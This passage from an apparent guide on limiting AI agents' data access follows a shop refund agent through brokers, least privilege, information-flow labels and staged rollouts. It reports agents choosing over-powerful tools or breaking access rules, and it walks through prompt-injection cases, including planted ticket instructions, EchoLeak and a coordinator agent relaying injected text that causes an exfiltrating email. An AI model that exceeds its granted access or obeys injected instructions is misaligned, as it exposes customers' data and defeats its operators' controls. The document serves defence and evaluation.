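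Ahmed tested some of these controls on 21 invented questions, with four user roles and two data sources. One agent turned each question into a database query and ran it. The other first checked the user's access, identified the right customer and made sure the query was valid. The agent without these checks broke the access rules on seven questions, and the other never did. When both gave an answer, each was right 90% of the time.

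The test was easy, though, because Ahmed gave both agents the same ready-made interpretation of each question, so neither could misread it. They also answered in under half a millisecond, much faster than a language model normally responds, which suggests that no model was used in those runs. The study shows that the checks work when a program is given the correct interpretation of a question, but not how often an agent would misinterpret one.

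### Keeping credentials away from the agent

An agent doesn't need to hold a database password to use the database. A broker, which is an ordinary program between the agent and the shop's systems, can hold it instead:

1. Priya logs in, and the shop opens a grant for her claim.
2. The agent asks the broker for the kettle order.
3. The broker compares this request with the grant.
4. If the grant covers it, the broker obtains a credential that opens only Priya's rows and expires in a few minutes.
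5. The broker runs the query, returns the permitted fields, and logs the request and its decision.

An agent that never holds a credential can't paste it into a reply or use it for another purpose. If a short-lived credential leaks some other way, it soon stops working. But a short expiry time doesn't make a credential with broad permissions safe. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so a token with the same permissions and a ten-minute limit would have allowed just as much damage.

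The broker has to check every request, not just the first. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule, which comes from 1970s computer security and is called complete mediation. It matters for agents because an agent may make a harmless first request in a conversation and then read a malicious ticket before making its fifth.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which are popular software for building agents. By default, all three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but they don't check whether the agent may make a particular call with particular details. If a shop uses one of them to give its agent a refund tool, the software won't stop a refund on the wrong order unless the shop adds that check.

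The check also has to run outside the model, because a model receives its instructions and the customer's text together and may follow the customer's text instead. As Laws puts it, "Anything enforced inside a prompt is a suggestion." The broker compares an order number with a list, and no wording in a ticket can change that comparison.

### Two conditions for staying within a grant

Zhou and Zhang set out two conditions that an agent's access should meet. The first is about the plan. The agent should choose a way of doing the task that needs only the permissions it already has:

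choose π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

Here g is the goal, such as settling the refund, and Π_q(g) is the set of plans that would achieve it well enough. A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π needs, G is what the grant allows, and ⊆ means "lies entirely within".

Suppose the agent needs to know whether the shop has already replaced Priya's kettle. It could read her earlier kettle orders, or it could send every kettle return to an outside analysis service and search the results. Either plan would work, but the second needs the records of thousands of customers. A program that limited that plan to its minimum permissions would still expose those records, so the agent has to choose the first plan.

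Models don't reliably choose the least powerful tool that a task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. The broker can refuse a plan that exceeds the grant, but the agent then has to find another plan.

Sometimes no plan clearly requires the least access. If Priya writes in Polish, one plan might send a single ticket to an outside translation service, while another keeps everything in the company but reads a year of her tickets for context. Neither set of permissions contains the other. Tests of agents tend to avoid such cases. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the ToolPrivBench benchmark excludes scenarios in which it is unclear which tool has more privileges. A company can't exclude them, so the data owner has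 to decide which disclosure is worse.

The second condition is about enforcement. The credentials and checks must allow nothing that the approved policy forbids:

α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, and ⟦P⟧ is everything it permits. M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement the policy, and ℰ(M(P)) is everything they let the agent do. The function α translates these actions into the policy's terms, so that "write to row 88213" becomes "refund Priya's kettle".

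Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service checks only that the credential is valid, so it would deliver any message to anyone. In the shop, a policy might allow one refund of up to £42 on Priya's order while the credential allows refunds in general. The shop can fix this by putting the limits in the credential or by having the broker check them before the request reaches the payment system.

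An agent with no credentials stays within its access limits, but it probably has no workable plan for its task. A company therefore needs to test both whether the limits hold and whether the agent can still do its job. These tests don't show whether the policy itself is sensible.

### A policy for the refund agent

The shop's policy for a single claim could look like this:

| Resource | Rows | Fields | Operations |
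|---|---|---|---|
| Products | All | Name, price, returns terms | Read |
| Orders | The order in the claim and this customer's earlier orders for the same item | Order number, item, price paid, order and delivery dates | Read |
| Customers | The verified customer | Name, customer number, postcode | Read |
| Tickets | This customer's tickets from the past year | Date and message, with card numbers and passwords masked; no staff notes | Read |
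| Refund proposals | The order in the claim | Item, reason, amount up to the price paid | Create one |
| Everything else, including payments and backups | None | None | None |

The remaining terms don't fit into rows and columns:

| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Identity | The refund agent's own account, acting for the verified customer |
| Purpose | Settling this claim; no marketing or model training |
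| Expiry | Each credential lasts ten minutes; the grant ends when the ticket closes, or after 14 days |
| Paying the refund | A support worker approves it after reading the staff notes |
| Widening the grant | The data owner, or someone she has named, approves it |

The policy gives the agent access to earlier orders for the same item so that it doesn't have to request more access for many ordinary claims. For less common needs, the agent can start with little access and request more. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, also recommends this approach.

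Only a person can approve more access. If a ticket contains the sentence "The manager has authorised a full account review", the agent may treat it as information about the claim, but the broker must ignore it. Zhou and Zhang make the same distinction between sources that help an agent choose among permitted actions and sources that can authorise new ones.

The shop requires a person's approval only for payments and for access outside the grant. Requiring confirmation of every step would be no safer in practice, because people who approve dozens of harmless lookups soon stop reading the requests.

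The limit of one refund proposal has to hold even if several agents work on the claim. If the refund agent asks two helpers to handle the claim and lets each propose one refund, both stay within their own limit, but Priya could get two refunds, £84 in total. To prevent this, the broker should keep one shared record for the claim and reserve the refund for the first agent that asks. It has to check the record and make the reservation in a single step, or two agents could both find the refund available.

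A lost connection can cause the same problem. If the agent sends a proposal and gets no reply, it may try again even though the first one went through. Giving both attempts the same reference number lets the refund system recognise the repeat. But Zhou and Zhang warn that an agent may rethink the task before it retries. It might ask for £30 and then £12, which look like separate requests, so the shop should also limit the total refund for each order.

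### One permitted request and two refusals

In her first message, Priya, a customer, writes, "My kettle arrived cracked, and you've already replaced it once." The agent needs the returns terms, both kettle orders and her tickets, and its access grant covers them all. It proposes a refund of £42. A support worker reads the notes, sees that the earlier replacement was also for a crack, and pays the refund.

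Next, Priya asks whether her neighbour's kettle was faulty too, and gives his order number. She may well have his permission, but the agent can't verify it. The row rule excludes his order, so the database returns nothing. It should return the same result for an order number that doesn't exist, or she could use the agent to find out which numbers are real. The database would also return nothing if the request came from an instruction hidden in a ticket.

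The third request is only partly permitted. Priya writes that her household has now had three kettles break, including one her husband bought from his own account, and asks for the voucher the shop offers after three faults. The agent can read her two kettle orders but not his. Ahmed lists three ways to handle such a request: refuse all of it, answer the permitted part with an explanation, or ask the user to narrow it.

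The second option works best here, provided that the explanation reaches Priya. An agent that counts two kettles without mentioning the limit would wrongly tell her that she doesn't qualify. The broker should therefore attach a note that the result covers only one account. The agent can then tell Priya this and suggest that her husband write in, without revealing whether he has an account.

To test the policy, the shop should have someone request the neighbour's order directly from the broker, using the agent's identity, and then try other order numbers, hidden fields and a £4,200 refund. This checks what the credentials allow, including access the agent wouldn't use in an ordinary conversation. Chatting with the agent isn't enough, because if it never asks for the neighbour's order, the shop won't learn whether the broker would have refused.

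### Experiments with permission systems

Researchers have built several systems that enforce such limits automatically. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate them and argues that evaluations should measure wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, find the smallest set of permissions for a plan and ask the user to approve it. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, check each tool call against rules that change as the agent works. Sharma and Grossman's AC4A attaches permissions to the data itself. Their results are difficult to compare because they measured different things:

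| System | Security result | Task success | User burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniScope, by Zhu and colleagues | Blocks calls outside the approved permissions | Not one of its three main measures | Confirmation rate of 18–60% in a simulation |
| Progent, by Shi and colleagues | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on one benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another | Maintained on both | 6% of rule changes needed approval on the first benchmark |
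| AC4A, by Sharma and Grossman | Blocked the forbidden actions in two demonstrations | Not measured | Not measured |

MiniScope uses the scopes in OAuth, a standard that lets an app use someone's account without the password. A scope is a named permission, such as reading a calendar. MiniScope treats a scope that allows more tool calls as broader, and a mathematical solver picks the narrowest combination that covers the agent's plan. MiniScope also keeps the user's credentials away from the agent.

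Zhu and colleagues tested a solver that picks the smallest set of permissions for a task, using invented requests for ten real services, including Gmail and Slack. Commercial language models given the same job found the smallest set only 70–83% of the time, and open-source models 20–34%. The solver added at most 7% to the running time, so there is little reason to leave this choice to a model.

MiniScope has three weaknesses for the refund agent. A permission to read mail covers all the user's mail, so MiniScope wouldn't stop a manipulated agent from opening the wrong message. It also takes the agent's plan as given, so it can't replace a needlessly intrusive one. Finally, staff would have to answer between 54 and 180 prompts a day if MiniScope's confirmation rates applied to each of the shop's 300 daily claims.

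Progent's rules can be much narrower because they cover the details of a call as well as the tool. For example, a rule can allow messages to Alice and nobody else. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver then checks whether each change would let the agent do anything new. Progent applies a change at once if it only removes permissions, but someone has to approve any change that adds them. A malicious email might cause the model to propose a new permission, but someone would still have to approve it.

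That makes the approver the weak point. Progent can send additions to a person for approval, reject them all or accept them all, but accepting them all gives up most of the protection. The 6% figure is the share of rule changes that need approval, not the share of tasks. If a task involved five changes and each had an independent 6% chance of needing approval, about 27% of tasks would need it at least once.

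The fall in successful attacks is large, but newer models may benefit less. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested another external check with two models from 2026 on the banking part of AgentDojo, the first of the benchmarks that Shi and colleagues used. Even without protection, none of the 20 attacks succeeded against either model. With the check, task success fell from 100% to 80% because a strict list of permitted payees blocked a legitimate first payment to a new one.

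This is a reason to keep the rules but make them less clumsy. None of the 20 attempts succeeded, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, and the test used only one kind of attack. The shop's row rule is unlikely to cause the same trouble, since a refund rarely requires access to another customer's order.

AC4A comes closest to the shop's policy. Each permission specifies a piece of data and an action, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. In the main demonstration, an agent with that permission couldn't read July or add an event in June. To book a flight, it needed separate permissions to create the booking and read the credit card. The same permissions applied when the agent used a web browser, where AC4A hid the forbidden parts of the page from the agent.

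Sharma and Grossman deliberately triggered many of the forbidden requests, so their demonstrations show that the blocking works but not how often agents would need it. Their system also has no natural way to express a limit such as "purchases under $200". Permissions last until someone removes them, so an agent given write access to change one event could later delete another on the same day. A refund policy would need both a price limit and an expiry date.

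### When a tool does more than its description

All three systems depend on someone correctly describing what each tool does. MiniScope's guarantee applies only to services that behave as specified. Progent can check the name and details of a call, but not what the tool then does with them. In AC4A, each application supplies a function that lists the permissions a call needs, and the system cannot independently verify that function.

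A function that decides what kind of action a call performs is easy to get wrong. In Sharma and Grossman's calendar example, the function looks for words in the call's name. "Reserve", "create" and "add" count as creating, "update", "edit" and "modify" count as writing, and anything else counts as reading. If a developer later added a call named "delete_event", an agent with read-only access could delete events.

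On web pages, AC4A leaves every element visible unless someone has listed it as protected. If the shop redesigned its order page and put the street address in a new box, the agent could read the address until someone updated the list. Sharma and Grossman consider writing and maintaining these descriptions the system's biggest practical limitation.

Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts", which would list the data a tool may read, the changes it may make, and everyone it may send information to. Someone would have to review the contract whenever the tool changed. Suppose a supplier updates a shop's order lookup tool so that it also sends each postcode to a parcel-tracking company. The tool's name and inputs stay the same, so checking only those would miss the change. The shop could catch it by running each new version in an isolated environment and recording which outside addresses it contacts.

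Access limits in the database make such mistakes less serious. If the lookup's credential gives access only to Priya's rows, the lookup can't return anyone else's order, even if its description is wrong. But the tool and the agent can still pass on whatever they are allowed to read.

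## Limiting where data can go after an agent has read it

The shop's refund agent may read Priya Shah's tickets, but it needs separate permission to pass them on. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that writes a report from approved records. It needs one further permission to show the draft to a reviewing agent and another to send the result outside the organisation. Row limits and short-lived credentials control only the reading. Once Priya's ticket is in the agent's context window, the database can't control where the text goes next.

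### The ways out

Replies are only one way out. Lahjouji and Colaco cite a test of systems with several agents, in which the internal channels raised total exposure well above what the final answers revealed. The refund agent has at least seven exits:

| Exit | How Priya's data could leave | A simple limit |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | The agent answers to an address that someone typed into the chat | Send only to the address on her customer record |
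| Outgoing messages | The agent emails her whole complaint to the courier | Fixed recipients and a form with a few fields |
| Web requests | The agent's search terms include her name and illness | No web access, or a short list of permitted sites |
| Other agents | A helper receives the full ticket to check one date | Pass on only the date |
| Long-term memory | A note about her hospital stay turns up in another customer's conversation | Separate memory for each customer, or none |
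| Logs | A monitoring tool stores her ticket where every engineer can read it | Record which tickets the agent opened, not their text |
| Model provider | The provider receives everything in the context window | Contract terms, or a model on the shop's own computers |

Web requests can leak customer data because the agent has to send an address or a search term to fetch a page, and either can contain that data. This risk is easy to overlook because fetching a page looks like reading.

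Logs can keep another copy of the data an agent reads, but the shop needs them to find out-of-scope access. Ticket numbers are enough to show which tickets the agent opened. To investigate a bad reply, someone will also need the text, so the shop could store full conversations separately for a few weeks and let only two or three people open them.

The contract with the model provider has to cover training and retention separately, because a promise not to train models on the shop's data doesn't set a date for deleting it. If the provider keeps each conversation for 30 days and the shop handles 300 claims a day, the provider holds about 9,000 conversations at any time. The shop should ask who can read the conversations, which other companies receive them, and whether the provider keeps some of them longer, for example to investigate misuse. It should also check that the terms cover the service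 it uses, because a provider's consumer app and business service can have different terms.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way to send

Some outbound channels become much more dangerous when an outsider can influence the agent. To steal data through prompt injection, an attacker needs three things: private data within the agent's reach, a way to get text in front of the agent, and a channel for the agent to send data out. EchoLeak had all three. The programmer Simon Willison popularised the name "lethal trifecta" for this combination in 2025. Under Meta's "Rule of Two", from the same year, an agent may have at most two of the three unless a person supervises it, and the third item includes changing records as well as sending data.

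The refund agent has all three too. Customers write the tickets, the tickets contain private details, and the agent sends replies. Removing any one of the three would stop this kind of theft, but each removal costs the shop some work:

| What the shop removes | How the agent would work | What the shop loses |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | It sees the complaint but no orders, customer records or old tickets | A support worker looks up every order again |
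| Untrusted text | Customers choose an order and a reason from a menu, and the agent never reads what they write | The agent can't deal with "you've already replaced it once", or with anything else the menu leaves out |
| A way to send | It drafts a reply, and a support worker reads and sends it | Customers wait for a worker, who has to read about 300 drafts a day |

The shop doesn't have to remove any of them completely. If the agent can read only Priya's records and reply only to Priya, an instruction hidden in one of her tickets can't make it steal anyone else's data or send hers to someone else in a reply. The shop must also block other ways for data to leave, particularly web requests and shared memory. This seems the best arrangement for refunds because the agent can still do nearly all of its useful work.

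An agent that can't leak data can still make a bad decision. A customer could write a ticket designed to make the agent propose a refund she isn't owed, which is one reason a support worker approves payments.

### Following one ticket with labels

Fixed recipients work less well when an agent has to write to many people. Suppose a support worker asks the agent to email a summary of Priya's complaint to the kettle's manufacturer, which compensates the shop for faulty goods. The manufacturer needs to know about the crack but not about Priya's hospital stay, which her ticket mentions to explain why she reported the crack late.

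Information-flow control tracks data after an agent has read it and restricts where the data, or anything derived from it, may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a Microsoft system that does this with labels. Each label records who may read a piece of data and whether it comes from a trusted source.

When the agent reads the ticket, the program that fetches it attaches a label that lists Priya and the support team as allowed readers and marks the source as untrusted because a customer wrote it. The agent also opens a warehouse report on that batch of kettles. The report's label lists the support team, the warehouse and the manufacturer as allowed readers and marks the source as trusted.

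**Summarising.** The agent writes a summary from both documents. The summary may go only to people who could read both, so the system takes the intersection of the two sets of readers:

R(summary) = R(ticket) ∩ R(report) = {support team}

The summary is also untrusted, because part of it came from an untrusted source. The label doesn't change even if the agent leaves out the hospital stay. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input a language model has used, so the system treats all of the input as used.

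**Sending.** Before the email leaves, an ordinary program checks that every recipient is on the list:

recipients ⊆ R(summary)

The manufacturer isn't, so the program blocks the email. Neither the wording of the summary nor anything a customer wrote affects this check.

To release the complaint, someone with the authority to share it, such as the head of customer service, reads the exact email and approves it for that recipient. In *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), a system that builds on this work, each approval covers one call and leaves the label unchanged, so the agent would need a new approval to send the same summary to the courier.

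The check has to happen before the agent uses a tool that both reads and sends data. Kravchenko and colleagues describe a tool that opens a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. A system that checks only what the agent has already read would allow the call and detect the problem after the email was sent.

Labels don't stop every leak. If the agent writes to the manufacturer only when a customer has been injured, even an email with no details reveals that someone was hurt. Costa and colleagues accept this kind of leak because preventing it would mean blocking almost any outgoing action after the agent had read something confidential.

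They also assume that attackers can't see what the system sends to the model, so their checks apply when the agent uses a tool. A company that doesn't want its provider to read the tickets needs a check before the text enters the context window. The provider counts as one more reader, so the model must not receive a ticket whose label doesn't list the provider.

### Planning without reading the data

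CaMeL, a design that several researchers have since extended, protects an agent from prompt injection by using two models, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, processes the untrusted text. For Priya's refund, the program might be:

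1. Fetch the order and the tickets.
2. Ask the quarantined model whether the customer reported damage within 30 days, yes or no.
3. If yes, propose a refund for the price paid.

The planning model never sees the tickets. A malicious ticket could still trick the quarantined model into answering "yes", but it couldn't add a fourth step that emails Priya's order history to a stranger. According to *SPA* (2026), CaMeL also tags each value with its origin and the people who may receive it, and checks these tags whenever the program calls a tool.

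The drawback is that CaMeL's program has to include every step the agent may need in advance. When a ticket mentions an earlier replacement, for example, the agent can open that order only if the program already includes that step.

Fides is more flexible. It hides data from the planning model only when reading it would make the agent's label more restrictive. The agent can then pass the hidden data to a tool, ask a quarantined model a narrow question about it, or read it in full and accept tighter limits afterwards. A yes-or-no answer carries so little information that a company might let the agent act on it even when the underlying text is untrusted.

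Zhou and Zhang point out that a "yes" to "Is this draft approved for external release?" should count only if it comes from a source authorized to approve the release.

### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested Fides with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Without any defence, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With Fides and its rules switched on, none did. The price was a large loss of useful work, even when nobody was attacking:

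| Tasks completed | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | Fides with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Messaging | 93% | 20% | 48% |
| Average of the four | 84% | 42% | 50% |

The rules are meant to block some of the lost tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which an attacker could have written. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused the names of hidden values or made unnecessary calls. Switching to OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, raised completion of the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

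Newer models lose less performance under CaMeL, but they still lose some. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL with five models on 112 tasks in which a coordinating agent delegates work to four specialists. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These runs had no rules about who may receive which data, so the loss came only from separating the planning from the data. A company that adds such rules could lose more.

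The newest models also resist many attacks without added protections. In the same study, 36.1% of simulated attacks succeeded against an unprotected GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. These results raise the question of whether a company with a good enough model still needs the added protections.

Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's score may reflect the attacks in the test more than the model, since attackers who adapted their methods have succeeded against every leading model in a large trial. About 14 of 949 attacks on Fable 5 succeeded, and a real attacker can try again. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a guard that refuses 99% of forbidden requests still leaves 1% for an attacker to look for. They also reviewed 11 real attacks on agents and classed most of them as failures to control the flow of information, including one that used ChatGPT's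 long-term memory.

### When one agent instructs another

Protecting each agent separately doesn't protect the whole system. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. One agent queried a database of job applicants, another sent notifications, and a coordinator instructed both. The task was to send a colleague a summary of the applicants, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database.

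The database agent and the coordinator treated the planted text as data and ignored its instruction. The coordinator then copied the summary, including the planted text, into its message to the notification agent. That agent treats whatever the coordinator writes as an order from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

Multi-CaMeL gives agents two separate channels. One carries instructions, and the other carries anything that came from a tool, which the receiving agent's planning model can't see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool data, so the protection doesn't depend on the coordinator behaving well. Labels on the data travel with it.

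In the simulated attacks, the average success rate across the five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. Adding the second channel lowered task success by only 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. The attacks that still succeeded with CaMeL in each agent all came through messages between agents, so a company that already uses CaMeL in several cooperating agents has little reason not to add the second channel.

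### Leaks without hidden instructions

An outsider can sometimes get private data from an agent without prompt injection. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) studied personal assistants that hold someone's private data and deal with other people on that person's behalf. The attackers only made ordinary-looking requests. Some presented the disclosure as teamwork on a shared document. Others inferred information from what the agent left unchanged, or asked in one channel and collected the answer in another.

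The assistants had detailed written instructions to check who was asking and to get the owner's consent. Earlier attacks had extracted only 1.9% to 3.0% of the sensitive items from assistants with these instructions, but the new ones extracted 43.8% to 75.6%. The instructions applied when someone requested information, but the model often didn't detect the request.

Shim and colleagues then moved the check outside the conversation with a system called FlowSeal. It labels records by owner and intercepts every attempt to write or share something, regardless of the agent's reasoning. Where necessary, a separate model compares the proposed text with the protected records. That model can make mistakes, but it doesn't receive the attacker's messages. Leakage fell to between 0% and 3.3% across all the tests. The agents completed 72.4% of legitimate tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best instruction-based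 defence.

The percentages are for personal assistants, so they don't apply directly to a support desk, but a support agent probably has the same weakness. A courier's employee might invite the refund agent to add "any useful background" to a shared spreadsheet of late deliveries, and the agent could treat this as routine paperwork.

Agents also disclose too much when nobody is trying to trick them. Shim and colleagues cite several studies that found this in routine tasks. In one of those studies, instructions to protect privacy reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. How often it happens depends a lot on the task and the tools, so the shop should measure its own rate. It could plant invented details in test claims, as it did to test the sanitised tickets, and look for them everywhere data can leave. Someone also has to look for paraphrases, because a search for "asthma" won't find "her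 breathing problems".

### When labels spread too far

The usual objection to information-flow control is that an agent soon can't do anything. Each document it reads can remove people from the list of permitted readers but never add them. After the ticket and the warehouse report, only the support team was left. If the agent next opened a payment record that only the finance team may read, the list would be empty, and it couldn't send its summary to anybody. Similarly, one untrusted email makes everything that follows untrusted.

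*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that strict rules have cut task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. But it argues that the usual comparison is unfair, because the protected agent gets no human help while the unprotected agent acts without the approvals a careful company would require. Labels can reduce the number of approvals needed, because the system has to ask a person only about actions it can't show to be safe.

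The agent Prudentia takes the labels and rules into account when it plans. It can also ask a person to vouch for a document instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can confirm the email once rather than answer ten separate requests. Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions than Fides and completed up to 9% more tasks without any.

If a user only skims an email before vouching for it and misses a hidden instruction, the agent will treat that instruction as trusted. Prudentia doesn't let users declare private data generally free to share. Kolluri and colleagues left that option out because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation, so a person has to approve each one.

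Kravchenko and colleagues keep the restrictive labels away from the main agent. When it needs information from an untrusted source, the system opens a temporary copy of the agent, which reads the material and returns only a few values in a fixed form. In their example, a support agent's copy reads a public web page and returns a ticket number, a severity level and a component name. The system then discards the copy, and the main agent can still update the company's databases. A malicious page could still cause the copy to report the wrong severity, so the company has to decide whether to trust the values.

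The evaluation covered 20 simulated corporate tasks with three models from 2026. Depending on the model, the protected agents completed 88% to 90% of their runs, and no attack succeeded in any of the 600 runs. With the protection relaxed, agents completed 90% to 92.5%, but attacks succeeded in 30% to 39.5% of runs. Completion depended mostly on the ways agents could recover from a blocked action. Without the temporary copies, completion with one model fell from 88% to 56.5%, and without suggestions for resolving a block it fell to 35%.

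This is good evidence that labels don't have to stop work, but it probably overstates how well the system performs. The researchers designed both the tasks and the rules, and the corresponding author works for Archestra, a software vendor. Two versions of Fides did much worse on the same tasks, partly because the researchers gave them rules that left out several of the restrictions being tested. The new system completed between 64% and 77% of tasks designed by others, again with no successful attacks.

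The shop can start handling refunds without labels. Its agent reads one customer's records, replies only to that customer and passes proposals to a support worker, so fixing the recipients provides most of the protection needed. Labels become worthwhile once the agent also writes to manufacturers and couriers, because what it may send then depends on what it has read.

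## Moving an agent from one stage of access to the next

The shop's policy sets out the most that its refund agent may read and where the data may go. The agent doesn't need all of that access on its first day. The shop can widen it in stages and ask for evidence before each one:

| Stage | Data | Operations | Human check | Evidence for entry | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
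| 1. Synthetic data | Invented orders, customers and tickets | Anything, inside a closed test system | Developers read the results | No credential within the agent's reach opens live data | A real record turns up in the test system |
| 2. Masked copy | Sanitised orders and customer records, invented tickets | Anything, inside the closed test system | Developers read the results | Good results on invented claims; the copy has passed its privacy tests | Someone identifies a real customer in the copy |
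| 3. Shadow running | Live records for one claim in 20, picked at random | Read; save drafts to a locked log | Support workers settle the claims without seeing the drafts | Good results on the copy; the database refuses other customers' records; hidden instructions fail | The agent gets a record outside its grant |
| 4. Supervised reading | Live records of the customer it is serving | Read; draft replies; propose refunds | A worker checks every draft before it goes out | Drafts match the workers' own decisions; the log shows no needless reading | Serious errors, or workers who miss planted ones |
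| 5. Unsupervised reading | The same | Read; reply; propose refunds | A worker pays the refunds and checks a sample of replies afterwards | Few corrections, from workers who demonstrably catch errors; an independent audit | A reply discloses something it shouldn't |
| 6. Narrow writing | The same | As before, plus refunds of up to £50 that go out after 24 hours | A worker can cancel during the delay | Attacks on simulated payments fail; cancelling works | A refund breaks the limit, or nobody can cancel it |

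These stages combine the shop's own controls with published schemes for giving agents more freedom. No standards body has issued them in this form. A company could skip stages for harmless data, such as a product catalogue, or keep an agent at stage 4 permanently.

Moving to stage 3 increases privacy risk the most, even though nothing the agent writes at that stage reaches a customer, because the agent and the model's provider start to see real complaints. A leak at an earlier stage would expose only records of people who are invented or whose identities are disguised.

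A company can also move an agent down several stages at once. If an agent at stage 5 gives a stranger Priya Shah's address, the shop should cut off its live access until it knows why, because the agent could still read the address at stages 3 and 4.

### Schemes from AWS, the Cloud Security Alliance and Singapore

*The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, sorts agents into four "scopes" and illustrates them with an agent that arranges meetings. In scope 1 it only looks for free times. In scope 2 it also offers to send the invitation and waits for approval. In scope 3 it books the slot without asking. In scope 4 it reads in a meeting summary that six people agreed to meet on Friday, and books that meeting although nobody told it to.

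AWS advises companies to start in scope 1 or 2 and move up as their confidence and security skills grow. In *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, AWS makes the vague condition of confidence more concrete by advising companies to record what the agent recommended, what the human decided and what then happened. If the three agree over a sustained period, people can check the agent's work afterwards instead of approving it beforehand, and eventually let the agent work on its own. AWS would do this for one type of operation at a time, so a good record on refunds wouldn't qualify the agent to change delivery addresses. AWS doesn't specify how much agreement is enough.

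Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) does give numbers. It names its levels after jobs, from Intern to Principal, and sets these conditions, among others, for promotion:

| Promotion | Minimum time at the lower level | Accuracy | Adversarial tests required |
|---|---|---|---|
| From reading to recommending | 2 weeks | No threshold | No |
| From recommending to acting within limits | 4 weeks | Over 95% | No |
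| From acting within limits to full autonomy in one area | 8 weeks | Over 99% | Yes |

An agent also needs a clean incident record, a security check, some measurable benefit to the business, and the approval of named managers. These conditions are easier to audit than "confidence". But a minimum time in weeks is not very informative by itself. In two weeks the shop's agent would receive about 4,200 claims, while an agent that helps with yearly accounts might have no work.

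The IMDA describes agents along several dimensions, not as a sequence of stages. An agent may work in a sandbox, internal systems or external systems, and it may read or write. Human involvement has four levels, from reviewing every action to only observing. The IMDA recommends a gradual rollout with continuous monitoring, and Conventus Law adds in its summary of the framework that the pace should depend on the risk. A company can use these dimensions to describe its own stages, but it still has to set the criteria for moving an agent between them.

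The Cloud Security Alliance's scheme gives agents real data too early for a data-access policy. At its lowest level, Intern, an agent already reads data from authorised sources, with no earlier stage on synthetic or masked records. The framework ranks this level as the lowest risk because the damage is limited to disclosure, wrong analysis and wasted computing. That ranking is sensible if the main worry is what an agent might do, but disclosure is the most serious of these harms if the main worry is customers' privacy. In that case, an Intern that can open the whole customer table is more dangerous than a higher-level agent that can open one order.

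The framework also requires adversarial tests too late. It gives automated refunds, within limits, as an example of work for the third level, but requires adversarial tests only for the fourth. An agent could therefore read customers' messages for six weeks and then start paying refunds before anyone had tested it with hidden instructions. The framework does require a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the system, before the third level. That test might cover hidden instructions, but a company shouldn't rely on that, because the framework lists the two kinds of test separately. An agent that reads strangers' text needs adversarial tests before it reads its first live ticket.

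### What each kind of evidence can show

A good result is useful evidence only if an unsafe agent would probably have got a worse one. Many results that companies collect don't meet this condition very well.

Task tests show whether the agent can do the job, but they can miss out-of-scope access completely. In Ahmed's experiment, the agent that broke the access rules answered correctly as often as the agent that followed them, so a company that looked only at correct answers would have rated the two equal. Zhou and Zhang make the general point that finishing a task doesn't prove that the agent stayed within its authority.

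The remedy is to score the steps as well as the answer. Ahmed suggests separate scores for understanding the question, finding the right customer, applying the access rules, choosing the tables and giving the answer. In the shop's tests, a correct refund should count as a failure if the agent opened a neighbour's order on the way.

Adversarial tests show what happens when someone tries to make the agent misbehave. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is weaker evidence, because a real attacker can try something else. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) illustrates both results. In auto mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a classifier to sort actions into safe and risky instead of asking the user to approve each one.

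Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to attack several models with hidden instructions in 72 scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode. But the attacks had been tuned to an older model, so the result shows only that these models resist attacks made for a different one. A real attacker would tune the attacks to their target.

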